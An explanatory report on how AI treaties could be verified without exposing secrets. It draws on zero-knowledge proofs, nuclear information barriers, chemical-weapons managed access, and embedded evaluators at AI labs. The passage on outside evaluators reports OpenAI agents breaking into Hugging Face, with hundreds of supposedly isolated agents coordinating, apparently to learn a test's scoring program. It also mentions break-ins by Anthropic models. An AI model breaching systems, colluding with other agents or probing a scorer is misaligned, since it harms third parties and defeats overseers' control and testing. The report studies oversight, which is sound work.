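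**A zero-knowledge proof** of a test result needs no shared hardware. Both sides have to define the claim exactly in advance, so a proof suits "this model scored below 40% on this test" better than an open-ended search for hidden behaviour. Proofs are still too slow for routine use on the largest models. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data without decrypting it, could in principle hide the weights too, but Tlaie and Farrell consider it far from ready for modern language models.

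Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. States that wanted an agreement soon would therefore probably have to rely on visits and guarded rooms, which expose more secrets than a mature enclave or proof would.

Inspectors could reduce the harm from exposing secrets by waiting before they examine a model, because secrets lose value over time. If rivals are about eight months behind, as CAISI estimated for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, eight-month-old weights would give them roughly what they could already build. But inspectors who waited that long might not find a forbidden training run until the state had already used the model.

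### Information barriers for nuclear warheads

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. Before a state dismantles a warhead under a treaty, inspectors want to confirm that the container said to hold the warhead really does. They can measure the radiation coming from it, but a detailed measurement could reveal the warhead's design. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on this problem from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative.

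An information barrier lets nuclear inspectors check plutonium without seeing the measurements. A detector and a computer sit behind shielding, and the computer compares the measurement with agreed limits, such as a minimum mass of plutonium and a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 of at most 0.1. The inspectors see only a green or red light. An enclave that reported only whether an AI model had passed a test would follow the same principle.

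The host must be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspectors must be sure that the green light is genuine. Either side could tamper with the device if left alone with it. One remedy is to build several identical devices, choose one at random for the measurement and take another apart. States could sample AI chips in the same way, but finding a hidden flaw among billions of transistors is much harder than checking a simple detector.

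In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a method that never records the secret. Suppose a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through to one detector. The host secretly preloads that detector with 700 counts, for a total of 1,000. It prepares every other detector in the same way, so a genuine warhead produces about 1,000 counts everywhere and reveals nothing about its shape. A fake produces an uneven pattern. The inspectors randomly choose which set of detectors to use on each warhead, including one they already accept as genuine, so the host cannot tailor the counts to a fake.

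Researchers have built prototypes of information barriers, but no treaty has yet used one to verify the dismantling of warheads.

### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has rules for protecting secrets during inspections. When one member suspects another of breaking the treaty and requests a challenge inspection, the host may use "managed access". It can remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists. It can also ask inspectors to enter only a certain number of buildings, which they choose at random. A host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in another way.

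Much of this could work in a data centre. The host could hide customers' names, cover unrelated equipment and let inspectors pick server racks at random. If it refused entry to a military server hall, it might have to let inspectors install a power meter outside.

The convention's timing would work less well for AI. The host can wait up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country before letting them into the site. Chemical weapons may leave traces that survive a clean-up, but an operator can stop a training run and delete its files within minutes. The convention also lets inspectors watch the exits and record the vehicles that leave, but an operator could send model weights out over a cable. An AI treaty would therefore need meters or committed logs in place before anyone became suspicious.

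Members of the convention requested no challenge inspections in its first 25 years, so this form of managed access is largely untested. But inspectors have made thousands of routine visits to chemical plants under rules that protect trade secrets.

### Why weights are harder to protect

An inspector who learned a warhead's design would still need plutonium and specialised factories to build the weapon. Someone who stole a model's weights would already have a working model, and would need far fewer chips to run it than the developer needed to train it. The owner may never notice the theft, because copying the weights leaves the original in place, whereas an inventory would reveal a missing warhead. Even if the theft is discovered, nobody can be sure of recovering every copy.

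Inspectors also have more to find out about a model than about a warhead. A few fixed measurements may be enough to identify a warhead, but testing a model's abilities can take thousands of questions, and testers often choose each question based on the previous answer. They would learn little from a green or red light, but every extra detail could expose more of the developer's secrets.

Model weights have one advantage over warheads, because inspectors can compare hashes to confirm that two files are identical without seeing either. Chips are more like nuclear material, because inspectors cannot copy them and can count them without seeing a model. A treaty could therefore allow broad access for counting chips and much narrower access to weights.

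### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have recently begun to show private evaluators more of their internal work. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the non-profits METR and Redwood Research documented the incident together, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Based on OpenAI's records of the agents, METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Outsiders could not have learned this by querying the finished model.

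By early October METR was also investigating break-ins by Anthropic's models. It proposes investigating such incidents by reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that may have encouraged the behaviour.

Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo also says that some severe risks may appear while a company is using a model internally, or may depend on how well the company monitors that use. It therefore wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. Apollo has an interest in this because it has been preparing to become such an evaluator, but the incident supports its argument.

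In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to host "embedded evaluators" with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, promised to do the same.

Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because details of its computing and training are commercially sensitive and other information could help malicious actors. It therefore shows such material to independent evaluators, who report their evidence and conclusions. The first evaluator it named was the consulting firm Accenture. On October 15 it announced that it had started to give employee-like access to a team from METR, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

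This arrangement works only if the public can trust the evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. But Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group. In an open letter reported by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they examine.

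OpenAI signed its agreements with four private evaluators on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the agreements did not provide the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, so it may still extend them.

METR has completed one examination of internal records and begun to receive deeper access at Anthropic, while OpenAI has signed agreements for more limited work. Neither company's announcement included results from an embedded evaluator. Both companies chose whom to let in, and they could probably sue anyone who leaked a secret. They would not be able to choose inspectors from a rival state or sue them for leaks.

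Secrecy rules can also discourage staff from talking to evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, a treaty that relied on interviews would have to specify what employees may tell inspectors without risking their jobs.
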